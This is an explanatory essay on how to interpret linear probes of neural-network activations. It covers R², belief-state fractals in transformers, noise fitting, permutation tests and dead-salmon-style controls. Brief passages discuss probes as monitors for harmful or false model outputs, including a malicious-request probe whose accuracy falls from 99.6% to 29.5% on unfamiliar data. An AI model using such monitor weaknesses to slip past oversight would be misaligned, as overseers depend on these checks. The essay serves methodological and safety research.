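# How Much Noise in a Probe's Fit an Interpretability Claim Can Tolerate

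## What a probe measures and what is claimed from it

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They often use a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from the numbers inside a larger network. The quantity might be the latitude of a city, the part of speech of a word, or whether a sentence is true. Researchers have used probes to argue that language models learn something about the world as well as about text, and to monitor models for hidden or harmful behaviour. A probe's predictions are almost never perfect, and people draw quite different conclusions from the same score. How much error is tolerable depends on the conclusion.

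### Activations and the residual stream

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers take as input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token at every layer. In Meta's Llama-2 language models, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. A single number rarely has one meaning, so a person can learn little by reading the list directly.

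Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes an update and adds it back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

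Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Attn is the attention step, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, an early layer's output stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. The stream can therefore hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will detect them as readily as anything else in the stream.

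### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the activation, w the list of weights, b the constant and ŷ the prediction. For a continuous target such as latitude, g leaves the sum unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, g is usually the sigmoid function, which converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it.

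The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted such classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers. The procedure is slightly older, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015 work on word embeddings. The thermometer comparison holds in one important respect, since training a probe doesn't change the network's weights. To train the probe, a researcher runs the finished network on many inputs for which the right answer is known, saves the activations at one layer and position, and adjusts w and b until the predictions come as close as possible to the known answers. For continuous targets, the usual method is ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

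Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that the later layers of a large network could learn any function that a small linear probe can learn, so the network could also extract any information that the probe extracts. A more elaborate probe might succeed by working out something that the network could not, which is a reason to keep the probe simple. This makes "decodable" a matter of degree. As *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, extracting the same information can take more or less data, and a simpler or more complex decoder.

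Even a linear probe has thousands of weights. With 4,096 weights and fewer than 4,096 training examples, it can nearly always match its training answers exactly, even if those answers have been shuffled. A score on the training examples therefore means very little. Researchers instead train on part of the data and report the score on the rest (the test set, or held-out data). The split has to keep near-duplicates on the same side. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot-control model for how much of its task remained, and they put each recorded run wholly on one side of the split. Otherwise the probe could have scored well on one moment because it had trained on the moment just before it.

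Four scores cover most of the literature:

- Mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and true value, and zero is perfect.
- R², or explained variance, is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. Perfect prediction earns 1, guessing the average every time earns 0, and a probe can do worse than that and go negative.
- Accuracy is the share of cases that the probe labels correctly.
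- AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

### What "represents" can mean

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of about 30,000 places in the United States through Llama-2 and trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict each place's coordinates. On the smallest model, the held-out R² was 0.799. The title uses the word "represent," but they caution in the methods section that good prediction does not imply that the model uses the information.

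Researchers use "representation" in weaker and stronger senses. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that people in machine learning often call every internal activation a representation. In that sense, the claim that a model represents a property is true before anyone trains a probe. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes linear decodability as the standard test of whether a model "has encoded" a feature, and by that test an R² of 0.8 is substantial evidence. Philosophers of cognitive science set stricter criteria. Harding requires that the activation carries information about the property, that the system uses this information to perform its task, and that the activation could in principle get the property wrong. Yetman also requires that the state plays a causal part in the system's behaviour. A probe score is evidence that the activation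 carries the information, but it doesn't show whether the other criteria are met.

It is clearer to drop the word and say which of these claims one means:

1. The quantity is decodable. A stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations better than guessing would.
2. The network adds something beyond what the input's surface gives away. The probe beats a predictor that sees only simple features of the input.
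3. The network uses the quantity. If a researcher changes that part of the activation, the output changes to match.
4. The fit holds on new data. The same probe, without retraining, works on kinds of input that were absent from its training set.
5. A safety decision may rest on the probe. The errors that remain are errors that the decision can bear.

### A probe for truth

An invented example shows how what a probe measures can differ from what is claimed from it. A researcher wants a probe for whether a statement is true. For each of a hundred countries, she writes ten differently worded sentences naming the capital ("Paris is the capital of France") and ten more naming another large city instead ("Lyon is the capital of France"). She runs all 2,000 sentences through a language model, trains a linear probe on a random three quarters of them, and gets 92% accuracy on the rest. Guessing would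 get 50%, so the label is decodable, at least from these sentences.

A colleague then writes a program that only counts words, without using the network, and it scores 95%. "Paris" appears only in true sentences and "Lyon" only in false ones, so the city's name is enough to predict the label. The probe may also have relied on the names, and so far there is no evidence that the network adds anything.

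A network cannot add information about its input, but its later layers can put that information into a more usable form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph. To test whether the network has made information more usable, the researcher rewrites her false sentences ("Paris is the capital of Italy") until every city and every country appears equally often in true and false sentences. The word counter's accuracy drops to 50%, while a retrained probe reaches 88%. Since neither name helps on its own, something in the network must have combined the city and the country.

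Does the network use the result? She deletes from each activation the component that lies along the probe's direction, and the model answers questions about capitals exactly as it did before. The network computed the match and, as far as this test goes, did not depend on it. (The test is not decisive. Barez and colleagues point out that a second copy of the information elsewhere could preserve the behaviour.)

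Suppose instead that deleting the direction makes the model get capitals wrong, and that pushing the activation along it makes the model agree that Lyon is the capital of France. This shows that the network uses what the probe found. But when she tests the probe on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy falls to 20%. The direction had tracked whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in every plain sentence but not in any negated one. The causal result still holds, but she was wrong to call the quantity "truth". Real probes have failed in much the same way. Yetman recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann trained truth probes on a Llama model and saw their accuracy drop sharply on negated statements, in some cases to below chance.

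Finally, suppose she has a much better probe, one that correctly labels 95% of true statements and 95% of false ones on every topic and phrasing she can find. A company wants to use it to catch false statements from a deployed assistant that makes a million statements a day, 1% of them false. Each day, the probe will catch 9,500 false statements and miss 500. It will also flag 49,500 true ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong. The same probe may be acceptable if a flag only sends the statement to a quick second check, but probably not if a flag cuts off the user.

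### Why no single threshold will do

Belinkov imagines an experiment that returns a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with, and the five claims call for different comparisons, so no single threshold, such as 0.8, works for all of them. To claim decodability, we compare the probe with guessing, and 0.8 is ample. To claim that the network adds something, we compare the probe with simple features of the input text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns that an R² of 0.6 may reflect only what is already available from the input. If simple features reach 0.78, a probe at 0.8 shows almost nothing about what the network adds, whereas a probe at 0.4 would be interesting if those features reached only 0.05.

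No probe score is high enough to show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, as Belinkov stresses, and the probe's training takes no account of what the network later does with the activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on. A high score on familiar data is also a poor predictor of the score on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests scored 99.6% on its own kind of data and 29.5% on an unfamiliar set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general mistake "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the measured quantity is not the one the claim is about.

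An R² threshold can select the wrong probe. The first progress probe that Bhardwaj and colleagues trained on their robot model had an R² of 0.95, but its output barely changed when they changed the instruction to name a different object, so it probably relied on the camera images alone. They trained another probe at a different layer and included swapped instructions in its training examples. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² was 0.33. Some of the drop came from rough labels and the choice of layer, and the second probe had been trained to respond to instructions. Still, the second probe would be more useful for checking whether the robot was making progress on its assigned task, and a cut-off of 0.8 would reject it.

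Low scores are no easier to interpret than high ones. Early probing papers sometimes took a low score to mean that the network did not encode the property. Yetman rejects this inference, as do Barez and colleagues, because a different probe might have found the property.

The five claims run roughly in order of how much work it takes to support them, but a claim does not always depend on the one before it. A monitor, for example, can be useful even if the network does not use the signal that the monitor reads. When Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the activation along their probe's direction, the robot's actions did not change as they should have if the model used that signal. They tried only one direction, at one layer and one strength, so this is weak evidence that the model does not use it. Yet an alarm built on the same kind of probe, which fires when progress seems to stall, distinguished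 disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks held out from the comparison's training data. For someone who only wants to know when to stop the robot, the rate of false alarms matters far more than the failed steering test.

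## What explained variance shows and what it hides

Researchers usually report the fit of a probe for a continuous quantity as an R². Because R² has no units, it is easy to compare across quantities such as latitude and birth year, but hard to picture. Simple arithmetic converts it into the size of a typical error. R² is much less informative about the kind of error a probe makes, and two probes with the same R² can capture very different information.

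### From R² to an error in years

Rearranging the definition of R² and taking square roots gives the error in the target's own units:

typical error = √(1 − R²) × standard deviation of the target

Suppose a probe predicts the birth years of people born at an even rate over one century. Always guessing the middle of the century gives a typical error of about 29 years, which is the standard deviation of an even spread 100 years wide (100/√12). A probe with an R² of 0.75 explains three quarters of the variance but only halves that error, to about 14 years, because the typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance.

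| R² | Error as a share of the target's standard deviation | Error in birth years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 3 |

The score also depends on who is in the dataset. If the same probe is still off by 14 years but the people come from five centuries, its R² rises to 0.99. If they all come from one quarter-century, its R² falls to −3, which is worse than guessing the middle of the period for everyone. A researcher can therefore raise R² just by collecting a more varied test set. Anyone comparing two R² values should first check that the targets had a similar spread.

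The typical error implied by R² can also mislead, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. A probe that misses everyone by 14 years gets an R² of 0.75, and so does one that is exactly right for nineteen people in twenty and 65 years off for the twentieth. Least squares also tends to pull predictions towards the average, by about a quarter of the distance at an R² of 0.75. The probe will therefore date people born at the very start of the century roughly 12 years too late.

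### Two quantities with one name

"Explained variance" has two meanings, and papers do not always specify which one they use. For a probe, it is the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts from the activations. It can also mean the share of the activations' variance that the target, or some small set of directions, accounts for. Papers on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of learned directions, normally use the second meaning.

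A probe's R² can differ greatly from the share of the activations' variance that the birth year explains. If one of an activation's 4,096 numbers holds the birth year exactly and the others vary just as much for unrelated reasons, a probe gets an R² of 1, yet the birth year accounts for about 0.02% of the activations' variance. If the activation instead records only how far the birth year lies from 1950, the birth year determines all of the activations' variance, but a linear probe for the year can score zero because 1910 and 1990 produce the same activation.

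A milder case comes from *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, in which Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial sequences. In one transformer, a single direction carried 96% of the variance of the final activations. The quantity they were looking for varies in two dimensions, so at least part of it had to lie in the other 4%, and keeping only the largest direction would have discarded that part.

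### Where the missing variance goes

An R² of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. This can happen for several reasons, and more data removes only some of them.

The labels may be wrong. If the recorded birth years are off by about 10 years, even a perfect probe scores only 0.89 against them. Better records, or an average of several independent records for each person, would raise that limit, but adding more people with equally bad records would not.

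The probe may have had too little training data. An unpenalised linear fit with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples has roughly twice the squared error on new data that the best linear probe would have, at least when the activations are roughly normally distributed. If the best linear probe would have an R² of 0.9, the fitted one will have about 0.8. With 80,000 examples, the excess error shrinks to about 5%. Penalising large weights also helps. Too little data is the only source of misfit that more training data reliably fixes.

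The network may also encode the target perfectly, but along a curve. Suppose it arranges the hours of the day around a circle, like a 24-hour clock face. A linear probe for the hour, counted from 0 to 24, gets an R² of only 6/π², about 0.61, however much data it has, because the hour is not a linear function of position on the circle. Linear probes for the horizontal and vertical position would each score 1.

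Curved encodings occur in real language models. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a Llama model long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution and found that its activations moved along a smooth curve as the distribution's mean varied. A set of linear probes, one for each of nine means between 300 and 700, distinguished the means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained only to separate 300 from 350 did steadily worse on pairs of means further along the curve.

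Interference from other features is harder to remove. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, so a probe for one feature picks up a little of the others. More training data helps the probe find weights that cancel some of this interference. Averaging also helps if the other features vary. With four differently worded sentences about the same person, averaging reduces a 14-year error to 7 years if the errors are independent. But a monitor that has only a single activation to work from can't use averaging, and averaging can't remove an error caused by the person's name, because the name appears in all four sentences.

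Finally, the network may encode only part of the quantity, or none of it, while the probe reads something correlated with it. No amount of data or averaging will make this fit good. This case is also the hardest to detect from R².

### A probe that knows only the continent

Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of the variance in the longitude of the world's cities lies between continents and 20% within them. Suppose also that a network encodes which continent a city is on and nothing else about its position. The best a probe can do is predict the average longitude of the city's continent, so it places Lisbon and Warsaw at the same longitude. Its R² is still 0.8, because it explains all of the variance between continents and none of the variance within them.

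There is a simple correction. If B is the share of the variance that lies between groups, then the R² that remains inside the groups is

R² within groups = 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − B)

When B is 0.8, an overall R² of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0 within continents, 0.85 to 0.25, and 0.9 to 0.5. The small increase in overall R² from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore takes the probe from explaining none of the variance in position within a continent to explaining half of it.

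The correction can give the same result for networks that store different information. Suppose a second network stores a blurred version of every city's own longitude, blurred just enough to give an overall R² of 0.8. Within a continent, its probe's squared error is no lower than if it had guessed the continent's average, so the formula gives 0 here too. But its predictions correlate with the true longitudes inside each continent at about 0.67, and a fresh probe trained on one continent alone would get an R² of 0.44. Both numbers would be zero in the first network, so the two networks support quite different claims despite having the same overall R². The same doubt applies at any scale. Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.799 came from places in the United States, where knowing only the state or region could have the same effect as knowing only the continent.

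### A shape predicted in advance

One way to find out what an approximate fit has captured is to predict, before looking at the activations, in detail how they should be arranged. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using artificial data for which they could calculate the expected arrangement exactly.

Shai and colleagues generated their sequences with hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step, it randomly stays in that state or moves to another, then emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens. The main process, called Mess3, has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three tokens with the same names. With the parameters they used, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. It then emits the token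 that matches its new state with probability 85%, and each of the other two tokens with probability 7.5%.

An ideal observer who knows these rules keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every token:

new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of three probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives the probability, for each pair of states, of moving from the first to the second and emitting token x. The observer starts by assigning each state a probability of one third. After the token A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

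Three probabilities that sum to one define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. When Shai and colleagues plotted the beliefs for all possible sequences, the points formed a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) explain this pattern in *Why Would Belief-States Have a Fractal Structure*. Each token applies one of three fixed functions to the current belief, and repeatedly applying a few such functions in random order is a standard way to draw fractals.

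Shai and colleagues then trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of these sequences, without including any hidden states or beliefs in the training data. They ran all 88,572 possible sequences of one to ten tokens through it and used ordinary linear regression to map the 64 numbers of the final residual stream to the three probabilities of the ideal belief. The regression had only 195 adjustable numbers, so it could memorise little of the data. Its predictions, plotted in the triangle, reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so the predicted probabilities were typically off by about 0.02.

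They ran several controls:

- They repeated the regression at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually and the error fell as the network's next-token predictions improved, so the shape was not there from the start.
- They fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with 1,000 different random splits. The error barely changed.
- They kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, again 1,000 times. The regression then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

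The shuffled control rules out the most obvious objection, that a projection from 64 dimensions to two could produce any picture. The 20/80 split is weaker evidence than it looks. The data contained every possible sequence, so almost any held-out sequence had near-copies in the training portion that differed only in the first token or two, and those tokens hardly affect the belief. The split rules out overfitting, which was unlikely with so few weights, but it doesn't test the probe on a new kind of input.

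Wentworth and Lorell were enthusiastic about the result, but they described the fractal as "very noisily embedded" in the activations and thought the noise would make its self-similarity hard to notice without knowing about it beforehand. Such noise is compatible with a high R². After a single token, each probability in the ideal belief has a variance of about 0.13, so an error of 0.02 (0.0004 when squared) would mean an R² above 0.99. But most of that variance lies between the corners of the triangle, just as most of the variance in longitude lay between continents. The differences that make up the fractal's fine detail are much smaller. For example, the ideal belief in state A is 0.989 after AAAA and 0.984 after BAAA. An error of 0.02 is large enough to obscure that difference but barely lowers R².

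### Beliefs or next-token predictions?

Shai's forum post of the same title (2024), which announced the result before the paper, drew an objection about what the probe had found. A commenter pointed out that in Mess3 the beliefs are a linear transformation of the next-token probabilities. The published transition tables bear this out:

P(next token is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state A)

The same equation holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the three next-token probabilities can recover the whole belief by subtracting and dividing. Training rewards the network for producing those probabilities, so a probe that finds them in the last layer may have found only the network's output.

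The fit is less automatic than the objection suggests. Apart from a normalisation step, a transformer's last operation is a linear map from the residual stream to the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. The final layer must therefore contain the logarithms in linear form, but the beliefs are linear in the probabilities themselves. A linear map from the logarithms to the beliefs that is correct at the three corners turns an even split between two states into 0.57, 0.57 and −0.14, instead of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Shai and colleagues' error was smaller. Even so, Mess3 cannot show that the network keeps track of anything beyond the next token, which was the objection's main point. The same overlap between beliefs and next-token predictions complicates the experiments in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which therefore include edits to the belief that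 leave the next-token prediction unchanged.

The commenter suggested a process with more hidden states than tokens, where different beliefs could imply the same next-token prediction. The paper includes one, which emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. This process has five hidden states and 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. For example, an observer who knows that the first random bit comes next gives the same 50/50 prediction as one who knows that the second comes next, but only the first observer should expect another random bit after that.

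On this process the regression failed at every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. They had reason to expect trouble at the final layer, where the network needs only the next-token prediction and can drop any distinction that doesn't affect it. A researcher who probed one layer, or even each layer in turn, would have concluded from the low scores that the beliefs were missing.

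To check that the fit reflected more than next-token predictions, they measured the distance between each pair of beliefs decoded with the probe. These distances matched those between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and those between the corresponding next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. This gap adds little independent evidence, because they had trained the probe to reproduce the beliefs, and any probe that did so would show a similar gap. The real evidence is that a linear probe could separate beliefs whose next-token predictions were identical. The joined vector gave the regression several times as many inputs, which makes this fit easier to achieve than the one on Mess3.

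Shai and colleagues showed that these beliefs are decodable and, for the random bits, that the decodable information goes beyond the next-token prediction. They say they did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a later test that edits activations through a belief probe.

Later fits of this kind range from nearly perfect to poor. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the fit for a transformer trained on two simple processes that influence each other had an R² of at least 0.992 for the beliefs about both. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests a harder case, where a hidden process with eight states shaped text that resembles ordinary writing. The best single layer gave an R² of 0.49. The most likely state according to the probe's output was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for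 an ideal observer. The paper calls the model's belief a noisier version of the ideal one. That may well be right, but an R² of 0.49 could also result if the model precisely computed something slightly different from the ideal belief.

### When the misfit has a shape of its own

Piotrowski and colleagues found a case of this kind. They trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and looked at the residual stream after the attention step and after the small network (the MLP) that follows it. After the MLP, the activations had the shape of the ideal beliefs. After attention alone, they formed a visibly different fractal. Compared with the ideal beliefs, the activations after attention look like a flawed copy.

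The difference comes from what attention can compute. Bayes' rule works recursively: the effect of each new token depends on the belief that the earlier tokens have already produced. A single attention step handles all the tokens in parallel. It computes a contribution from each earlier token separately and adds them up. Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best belief would be under that restriction, and arrived at a sum:

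constrained belief = π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s alone) − π]

Here π is the belief before any tokens arrive, one third for each state. Each token adds the correction it would make if it were the only token the observer had seen. In Mess3, the correction from a token n steps back is multiplied by (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states.

With one of their settings (x = 0.15, and a matching token 60% of the time), the two rules give similar results on short sequences. After A and then B, the ideal belief is about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) and the constrained one (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). They differ more when a token repeats. After ten As in a row, the ideal belief gives state A a probability of 82%, because each further A was already likely and adds little. The constrained belief reaches 92% because it is a sum that can't discount predictable tokens. For a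 probe trained on the ideal belief, such gaps would count as error. They depend only on the tokens, so rerunning the same sequences would reproduce them and collecting more data would not shrink them.

Plotting the constrained beliefs for all sequences gave a fractal that closely matched the one after attention. This resemblance alone would be modest evidence, but the equation also makes predictions about the network's parts. Attention should fade by a factor of (1 − 3x) with each step of distance and should hardly depend on which tokens appear. The vectors that attention adds for the same token should all point in the same direction. Piotrowski and colleagues confirmed the predictions about both the attention pattern and the vectors.

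The most convincing check is a case where the network should fail. When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign from one step to the next. A single attention head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. The one-head transformers did learn a distorted shape and predicted worse. Two-head transformers learned the right shape, with one head supplying the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

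The theory has gaps. The match is close when the matching token appears between 20% and 60% of the time and loosens gradually outside that range. For the first two positions in a sequence, the equation gives the token's initial vector the wrong sign, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why. They also have no equation for how the MLP bends the constrained shape into the ideal one. The detailed analysis covers one layer and one family of processes, although the published version extends it to deeper networks, where later layers refine the beliefs.

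Even so, the result shows that the leftover variance in a probe's fit shouldn't be assumed to be noise. Calling it noise is a testable claim, because noise should not be predictable from the input. Here it was predictable, and discovering that required working out what else the network might be computing and comparing the activations with that. In a three-state toy process, the alternatives are few enough to write down. For a language model's belief about a person's birth year, nobody yet has an equation for what the errors should look like, so an unexplained 20% could be any mixture of bad labels, interference, curvature and a different quantity from the one being probed.

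## Fits produced by chance and by untrained networks

The variance a probe explains can also mislead, because a probe often explains some variance even when there is nothing to find. With enough weights, it can fit random numbers. It can also score well on an untrained network, because the network passes on much of its input. There are standard checks for both problems, but the second is easy to misread.

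### How well a probe fits noise

Suppose a researcher replaces the birth years in her dataset with random numbers and fits an ordinary least-squares probe, with no penalty on large weights. If the probe has p inputs and n training examples, its expected R² on those same examples is

expected R² = p / (n − 1)

Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves this for normally distributed noise. The formula has a geometric explanation. Subtracting the average from the n random targets leaves a vector that points in a random direction in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The probe can reproduce the part of the vector that lies in the p dimensions its inputs span, and on average that part has p/(n − 1) of the squared length.

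With 4,096 inputs and 8,000 examples, the expected R² is 0.51. A second formula from Soch gives a standard deviation of about 0.008, so R² barely changes from one set of random numbers to the next. With 80,000 examples, the expected R² falls to 0.05.

For yes-or-no labels, Thomas Cover worked out the corresponding result in 1965. He counted how many ways of labelling n points in d dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly:

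C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

Orhan (2014) derives this in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points stays separable with at least one label for the new point. It stays separable with either label if the boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through the new point removes one dimension, so C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

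A linear probe can separate every labeling of n points in d dimensions when n is at most d. At n = 2d, *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the separable share as exactly half. A probe's constant term counts as one extra dimension, so d is 3 for points in a plane. For four such points, no three of them on a line, a straight line can separate 14 of the 16 labelings.

In high dimensions, the share of random labelings that a probe can fit drops abruptly as the number of points grows. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labeling of 4,097 points and half the labelings of 8,194. By Orhan's approximation, it fails on fewer than one random labeling in 100,000 at 7,800 points and succeeds on fewer than one in 100,000 at 8,600. These figures assume that the points have no special alignment. Real activations are often aligned, and *Separation Capacity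 of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labelings are then separable.

### Held-out scores and shuffled labels

A fit to noise disappears on held-out data. The noise-fitting probe with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples has an R² of about −1 on new examples, and a classifier trained on coin flips gets about half of new coin flips right. To avoid wasting data, researchers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the examples into five or ten parts, hold out each part in turn, and average the scores.

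With four sentences about each person, a random split would let the probe score well on test sentences by memorising people's birth years from the training sentences, so all of a person's sentences belong in the same part. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cross-validates a probe that predicts which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations, and it likewise keeps all trials that used the same passage of text in the same part.

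A held-out score can still be lucky, especially on a small test set. A permutation test measures how lucky it would have to be. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, reruns the whole analysis, including the training of the probe, and records the new score. She does this B times and counts the number k of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. The p-value, meaning the probability of so high a score if the labels had nothing to do with the activations, is

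p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real order of the labels, which is one more random order if the labels are unrelated to the activations. Its score is then equally likely to take any rank among all B + 1 scores. If none of 99 shuffles scores as high as the real order, p is 0.01.

Without the extra 1, a p-value can be exactly zero, which is a problem when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and these would stay zero after any correction for the number of tests.

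How the researcher shuffles also matters. If she shuffles birth years sentence by sentence, the four sentences about one person end up with different years. The probe can then no longer gain from recognising people, so the shuffled scores are low and a leaky split looks highly significant. If she shuffles the years between people instead, the leak raises the shuffled scores as well and becomes visible. (Control tasks, which assign random labels by word, rely on the same idea.)

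### Thirty-two layers and a dead salmon

A researcher who probes a 32-layer model and tests each layer at the 5% level gives chance 32 opportunities. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so tests on them are correlated and the risk is usually lower than 81%, though it can still be far above 5%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers the threshold to 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles to reach, however good the probe is.

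Another remedy is to apply each shuffle to all layers at once, keep only the best score from each shuffle, and compare the best real score with those. This accounts for the correlation automatically. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this method in a search for the feature whose activity differed most between two conditions. The largest real difference was 31.55. The largest difference in each of 200 shuffles averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.

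*Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the answer that the language model DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose on four-option questions, where guessing gets about 25%. An attention probe, which combines information from many tokens, reached 28.24% at its best layer when trained on random labels. Choosing the best layer probably accounts for some of the excess. A linear probe trained on the real labels reached 31.85%, which is about 7 points above guessing but less than 4 above the random-label result. The attention probe trained on the real labels reached 87.98%, too high to be plausibly explained by chance.

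The standard example of the danger of multiple testing comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They compared activity during the photographs with activity at rest in 8,064 voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in sixteen voxels, several of them clustered inside the brain cavity.

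At a threshold of 0.001, about eight of 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. The cluster made the result look more convincing, but smoothing the images had made neighbouring voxels correlated, so chance results could also cluster. After correction for multiple comparisons, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

The mistake was common at the time. In the longer paper that followed, Bennett and colleagues counted brain-imaging studies from 2008 in five journals and found that between 25% and 40% had not corrected for multiple comparisons, depending on the journal. They distinguish this mistake from selecting a result by its score and then reporting the same score. For example, a researcher who reports the test score of the best of 32 layers, chosen by that score, will overstate the fit even if the signal is real. Choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on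 another avoids this, as does fixing the layer in advance. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of human brains, does not choose layers for its main results after seeing the scores.

### A language model that never learned

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues repeated the salmon experiment on the language model BERT. They replaced all its weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Many did at p < 0.05, and a simple sentiment probe also scored above chance.

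As in the salmon study, the correlations come from running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. Méloux and colleagues left out the correction on purpose and expect that it would remove the correlations. The probe succeeds for a different reason. The words of a review predict its sentiment, and a random network doesn't erase them. Multiplying activations by random weights roughly preserves the distances between them when there are many dimensions, and the residual stream carries the original word vectors forward whatever the layers add. A probe can therefore learn which words go with positive reviews, much as the word counter did in the invented example about truth.

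Méloux and colleagues propose testing probes against randomised networks. The researcher builds B randomised versions of the network, trains a probe on each in the same way, and uses the permutation formula, where k is now the number of randomised networks that match the real one. They tried this on three tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each task.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT scored well above chance, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks, although the gap grew in the later layers. This is only weak evidence that the trained BERT adds nothing. Each probe had 768 weights and only about 900 training sentences, and this shortage of data lowered all the scores and could have hidden a real difference.

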